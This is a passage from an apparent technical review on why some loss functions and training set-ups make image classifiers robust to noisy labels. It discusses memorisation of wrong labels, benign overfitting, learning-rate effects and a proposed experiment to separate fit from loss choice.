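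Classifier B is right on the 360 correctly labelled inputs it fitted. It is wrong on the 240 correctly labelled inputs it did not fit and on the 240 mislabelled inputs it fitted. On the other 160 mislabelled inputs, it predicts a class other than the given label, so at best it is right on all of them.

In general, if a classifier fits a share c of the correct labels and a share w of the wrong ones, its accuracy on the true classes of the training inputs is at most

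(1 − η)c + η(1 − w).

Its training accuracy is (1 − η)c + ηw, which does not determine this limit on its own. The shares Wang and colleagues counted on CIFAR-10 give a limit of 68% for cross-entropy, 81% for MAE and 93% for IMAE. Clean test accuracy followed the same order, but training accuracy was highest for cross-entropy and lowest for MAE. Three losses are too few to prove much, but a causal claim has to be about the wrong labels a network fits, counted separately from the correct ones.

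### Changing the learning rate instead of the loss

Ou and Zhang describe each loss by the weight it gives to each training example. To measure how strongly wrong labels influence a network during training, they recorded every example's weight at every step, multiplied it by the learning rate, and divided the average for correct labels by the average for wrong ones. A ratio above 1 means correct labels had more influence on average than wrong ones. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with the "worst" human labels of CIFAR-10N.

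| Loss | Accuracy with correct labels | Points lost with human errors | Weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.6 | 28.5 | 0.53 |
| GCE, q = 0.4 | 90.4 | 21.9 | 0.72 |
| SCE | 89.9 | 15.8 | 0.86 |
| AUL | 89.9 | 12.1 | 1.11 |
| MAE | 89.3 | 10.4 | 1.32 |
| AGCE | 82.6 | 21.7 | 1.28 |

For the first five losses, a higher ratio goes with a smaller drop in accuracy. AGCE is an exception, with a ratio almost as high as MAE's but a drop twice as large. The ratio also can't be treated as an independent cause. MAE gives little weight to any label to which the network assigns a low probability, so once a network has stopped fitting a wrong label, that label's weight falls and the ratio rises.

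A more direct test is to keep the loss fixed and change the training schedule. Ou and Zhang trained networks on MNIST with symmetric noise, using a constant learning rate. With MAE, clean accuracy stayed high at first, but after enough epochs the network fitted the wrong labels and lost accuracy, as it did with cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, either raising or lowering the learning rate made the network robust. They report these results only as curves. On CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise, Lemire Paquin and colleagues raised GCE's accuracy by 12 points by changing the schedule.

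Ou and Zhang suggest that at a low learning rate, the network doesn't learn the correct labels well enough for the wrong ones to dominate the gradient, while a high rate makes training noisier, which discourages memorisation. Their results show that a loss's robustness can depend on the learning rate schedule. They don't prove that fitting the wrong labels is what harmed performance, because the learning rate may also affect which features a network learns.

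They also made MAE fit the correct labels. MAE's weight depends on the margin, log(p/(1 − p)), which averages about −5.1 on CIFAR-100 before training. They brought the margin closer to zero by multiplying it by a constant below 1 before computing the weight. With 40% noise the constant was about 0.51, which raises the weight of a typical image at the start of training from 0.006 to 0.064. The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100, with cross-entropy figures from an earlier study.

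| Loss | Correct labels | 40% symmetric noise | 80% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.3 | 39.9 | 7.6 |
| MAE | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| MAE, scaled margin | 71.0 | 60.6 | 24.4 |

With the scaled margin, MAE matched cross-entropy on correct labels and beat it by about 20 points at 40% noise. On a 400-class part of WebVision, scaling raised MAE's accuracy from 0.25% to 71.87% in a single run, slightly above cross-entropy's 70.16%. MAE's robustness therefore does not come from failing to learn correct labels. The results of Staats and colleagues, who used a smaller logit bias, also support this conclusion. But the scaling constant had to be tuned for each noise rate. Adding a fixed amount to the margin, which is equivalent to a logit bias, gave at most 50.0% at 40% noise.

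### Fitting every wrong label with little harm

Incomplete fitting isn't necessary for robustness if a classifier can fit every wrong label and still do well on new data. Researchers call this benign overfitting. In theoretical work, the term means that a classifier has zero training error on noisy labels while its clean error approaches the lowest possible value as the training set grows.

Most of the theorems for classifiers use simple data with two classes, labelled 1 and −1. Each input is its true label times a fixed vector μ, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of p dimensions. Some of the n training labels are flipped. A simple linear classifier shows how a complete fit can be harmless. Its weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its given label.

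Take 1,000 training examples, a million dimensions, 20% flipped labels and a squared length of μ equal to 200σ². Two quantities, in units of σ², decide the prediction on a mislabelled training example:

- The example's own noise is part of the weights, and it contributes about 1,000,000 towards the wrong label.
- The class pattern that the examples share contributes 1,000 × 0.6 × 200 = 120,000 towards the true class. The factor 0.6 is the 80% of correct labels minus the 20% of flipped ones.

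On a mislabelled training example, the contribution from the example's own noise is much larger than the contribution towards the true class, so the classifier fits every wrong label. A new input's noise is not part of the weights, and the input barely overlaps with the directions that store the memorised errors. Its score therefore contains only the 120,000 towards the true class and chance overlaps of about 33,000 with the training noise, and the classifier makes a mistake on roughly one new input in 8,000.

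With 2,000 dimensions, an example's own noise contributes only about 2,000, and the same classifier no longer fits the flipped labels. Another linear classifier could still fit them, but its weights would have to depart from the class pattern.

Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) report in *Benign Overfitting in Classification* that the theorems for linear classifiers on such data require the number of parameters p, which in a linear model is also the number of input dimensions, to be at least of order n log n, and in some proofs n². For 50,000 examples, these are about 540,000 and 2.5 billion. The distance between the class centres must also be large enough relative to the noise, typically at least of order σ√(log n). Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett extended benign overfitting to two-layer networks trained by gradient descent, again when p grows faster than n and the classes are well separated. If the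 input dimension is what matters for deep networks, CIFAR-10 falls far short, with 50,000 images of 3,072 values each.

Wen and colleagues study the case in which p is a fixed multiple of n. They train a linear classifier with the logistic loss, which makes it converge to the one that separates the training data by the widest margin. Their theorem has three parts:

- With correct labels, the error of this classifier shrinks towards zero as n grows.
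- With a fixed share of flipped labels, its error on correctly labelled data stays above a fixed level however large n becomes.
- On the same flipped labels, some earlier point in training gives a classifier whose error does shrink towards zero.

The second and third parts compare classifiers with the same loss, data and number of parameters, so within this model the harm comes from the longer training that produces the complete fit. The guaranteed harm may be small, because the lower bound never exceeds 2.3% and falls quickly as p/n grows. But in simulations with 40% of the labels flipped, complete fitting also did damage at sizes where the earlier theory predicts it should eventually be benign.

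### ImageNet and network width

Wen and colleagues began with a difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs fitted the training data without harm. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 500 epochs, instead of the usual 90, performed best partway through, and its validation loss then rose while its training loss kept falling. ImageNet has about a million images, and the network has on the order of ten million parameters. Wen and colleagues believe the difference arises because ImageNet also contains mislabelled images and images that fit several labels.

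The comparison alone can't show that incomplete fitting causes the robustness, because the networks, datasets and training lengths all differ. Validation loss can also rise because a network becomes overconfident, even if its accuracy doesn't fall. The follow-up experiments are more informative. When some of the CIFAR-10 labels were flipped, validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply. With 20% of the labels flipped, widening the network left accuracy at the best epoch unchanged and raised accuracy at the last epoch. Long training therefore hurt wider networks less, as the theory suggests, and early stopping helped them less.

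Wen and colleagues also changed which labels the network fits. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped, they trained a ResNet-18 as usual until epoch 132, then skipped any training image whose given label differed from the network's prediction. On ImageNet they did the same with a ResNet-101 from epoch 89, skipping images whose label was not among the network's five most likely classes. In both cases, validation accuracy kept rising, whereas it fell when training continued with every label.

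This is strong evidence for the causal claim, because the loss stayed the same and the runs shared a starting point. Accuracy on the whole training set rose in both networks, so total training error would again have been misleading. But the rule skips difficult images with correct labels as well as mislabeled ones, and we can't tell from the ImageNet run how many of the skipped labels were wrong.

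### Memorised errors alongside a learned rule

Liu and Lu found that two-layer networks can learn modular addition while memorising wrong answers. They also applied their frequency filter to a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its final layer.

| Transformer | Correct training labels fitted | Wrong training labels fitted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
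| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

The unfiltered transformer fitted every wrong answer and still answered 76.8% of new sums correctly (guessing would get less than 1%), so complete fitting didn't destroy generalisation here. Filtering reduced the fit to the wrong answers and raised test accuracy by 11 points without retraining, which suggests that fitting the errors had lowered accuracy.

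Filtering also improved test accuracy in two-layer networks trained without any wrong answers, so part of the gain must come from something other than suppressing memorised errors. Liu and Lu's filter relies on knowing that the solution to modular addition is periodic. When they instead pruned neurons with a score that doesn't use this knowledge, the gain was much smaller. The rule and the memorised errors share neurons, so an experimenter can't simply remove the errors.

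Size and regularisation matter in these networks too. Once a network was large enough to fit every wrong answer, making it larger left test accuracy the same or better. With stronger weight decay, a network had to be larger to fit them all. One design used the same weights for both numbers being added, so it always gave a + b and b + a the same answer and could not memorise arbitrary errors. Stronger weight decay helped this design by making it ignore the errors.

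*On information captured by neural networks* (2023) measures memorisation by how much information the weights contain about the training labels. This information must be large for training error to fall below the noise level. With cross-entropy loss, if the noisy labels have entropy H per example and the expected training loss is J, the weights must hold at least n(H − J) nats of information about the labels of n examples. For 50,000 images, ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, H is 1.55 nats, so reducing the loss to zero requires about 77,600 nats, or 14 kilobytes.

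A ResNet-18's 11 million parameters take up 44 megabytes at the usual 32-bit precision. Memorising all the labels needs only a tiny fraction of this storage, which helps explain why a network can do it and still learn the classes. The bound doesn't show how much damage the stored labels do. The same work limits the label information in the weights by updating the main network with gradients predicted by a second network that never sees the labels, and reports some robustness to label noise.

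### Adding wrong labels instead of replacing correct ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, reported high accuracy at noise rates that seem too high for successful training in other experiments. They kept every correctly labelled example and added randomly labelled ones.

| Dataset | Random labels added per correct one | Share of labels that are wrong | Clean accuracy |
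|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (true class among the top five) |

Most later studies replace correct labels instead. Flipping 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels leaves 10,000 correct ones, while the CIFAR-10 row above has all 50,000 correct labels and half a million random ones. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining wrong ones. On MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

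Their main experiments also made complete fitting impossible. They created the wrong labels by repeating images, so with 100 random labels per correct one, each MNIST image appears 101 times with conflicting labels. A classifier gives one prediction per image, so it can match only one of those labels. On average the true label appears 11 times and each other label 10 times, but chance variations of about three are enough to make a wrong label the most common for most images. A network that matched as many given labels as possible would predict the true label for only about 16% of its training images, so the network that scored 91% on new digits had clearly not done that.

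In a smaller test with 2,500 correctly labelled digits, they attached the random labels either to repeats of those images or to new images, and the results were almost identical. The network could have memorised the labels on the new images, but without training accuracy for this test, it is unclear whether it did.

Rolnick and colleagues tried four learning rates at each noise level and kept the best, which was generally lower for noisier data. Larger batches also helped. The researchers explain both results by averaging. Within a batch, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel, and the small surplus of correct labels determines the direction of the update.

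They then simulated an infinitely large batch by training only on correct labels with the expected loss under the noise,

−log(p of the true class) + α × (average of −log p over all classes),

where α is the number of random labels per correct one. With ten classes and α = 10, this is cross-entropy with a target of 0.18 for the true class and 0.09 for each of the others. Accuracy on MNIST did not fall as α increased.

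The expected loss matches ordinary cross-entropy on the noisy data but leaves no individual wrong labels to memorise. The damage in ordinary training must therefore come from the particular wrong labels the network is trained on, which fits the view that cross-entropy has the right optimum but fails on finite data. But those labels can harm a network by being memorised or by making each training step more random, and the simulation removes both effects.

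### Limiting the classifier's capacity

A classifier can also leave wrong labels unfitted because it is too simple to fit them. One example is the linear classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained on existing features with ordinary cross-entropy. A ten-class linear classifier on the 2,048 features from a ResNet-50 has only about 20,000 weights for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

They compared classifiers on CIFAR-10 as they raised the share of flipped labels. A linear classifier on raw pixels had low but steady accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch did much better when the labels were correct, but lost accuracy as the noise increased. Linear classifiers on pretrained features were accurate and steady, whether the features came from a network trained on ImageNet, a network trained without labels on the CIFAR-10 images, or DINOv2, a large model also trained without labels.

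The raw-pixel result suggests that limited capacity can produce the steadiness without pretraining, and that feature quality determines accuracy. The second set of features is also informative because it needs no outside data. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many wrong labels each classifier fitted, so low capacity is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the steadiness.

On the human labels of CIFAR-N, the classifier on DINOv2 features beat the leading methods on five of the six label sets.

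| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote | CIFAR-10N, worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 98.7 | 95.7 | 83.2 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | 96.3 | 73.8 |
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.1 |

Networks trained from scratch with the best robust losses reached about 82% accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10N labels and 60% on CIFAR-100N. The features therefore matter more than the choice among good losses, and a study can't attribute its gains to incomplete fitting unless it holds the features fixed.

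Zhu and colleagues also estimated that human errors change the most common label of no more than about 4% of images, even for the worst CIFAR-10N labels. For nearly all images, the most common noisy label is still the true class, so a classifier that learned the general pattern of the noisy labels would be almost as accurate as one trained on correct labels.

### Confounders

Learning rate, training length, width, batch size, weight decay and pretraining can all change how much a network fits, and each can also change its accuracy in other ways.

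Width and pretraining make it especially hard to tell whether incomplete fitting causes the robustness. A wider network can memorise more easily, yet it is more accurate at the end of training. A linear classifier on pretrained features can memorise far less, and it is also more accurate. The correlation between fit and accuracy across set-ups could therefore be positive, negative or zero, depending on which set-ups a study includes.

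### A decisive experiment

A decisive test would vary the fit and the loss one at a time, holding the other fixed. CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise would be suitable, because the experimenter knows which 20,000 labels are wrong. Every run would start from random weights and use the same network, learning-rate schedule, batch size and weight decay.

The experimenter would vary the fit by leaving a random part of the wrong labels out of the loss and training until the network fits at least 99% of the remaining labels. Leaving out none, 5,000, 10,000 or all 20,000 would give a training error on the full set of roughly 0%, 10%, 20% or 40%, if the network doesn't happen to predict the omitted labels. Every run would use the same correct labels. If fitting wrong labels causes the loss of accuracy, clean accuracy should rise steadily as more of them are left out. Ordinary training and the oracle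 that Toner trained already provide the two ends of this scale, but not the shape of the curve between them.

The experimenter would repeat every run with three other losses, squared error, GCE and the scaled MAE, again training until the network fits 99% of the included labels. If the accuracies match those from cross-entropy, the choice of loss affects accuracy only through the labels it leaves unfitted. If they differ, the loss has some other effect, perhaps on how far the wrong predictions spread around each memorised image. The experimenter should also measure each network's accuracy under Gaussian noise and under a strong attack, since the answer may differ between input noise and label noise.

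Some losses may never reach a 99% fit from random weights. Olmin and Lindsten solved this for MAE by starting from weights that had already memorised the labels. A comparison using this method would need to start every loss from the same weights, and it would show only whether training with each loss stays at the memorised solution or moves away from it.

Randomly omitted labels may not resemble the ones a robust loss leaves unfitted, which include correct labels on unusual images. A further experiment could avoid this problem by training one network with GCE and then a second with cross-entropy on only the labels that the first one fitted. If the second network is as accurate as the first, GCE's advantage comes from the labels it left unfitted. If the second is less accurate, GCE must also help in some other way.

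Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Olmin and Lindsten changed only the starting point, keeping the loss and data fixed, and the network that fitted the wrong labels did worse. Wen and colleagues changed the fit at a fixed loss by skipping images, but didn't control which labels were skipped. Hu and colleagues came closest to varying the loss at a fixed training error when they compared squared error with cross-entropy, but their labels were correct and they mainly measured resistance to attacks. Flooding sometimes improved accuracy on clean images while leaving training error at zero, so a positive training loss can help even when every label is fitted. None of these experiments varies the loss and the share of fitted wrong labels independently in the same network.
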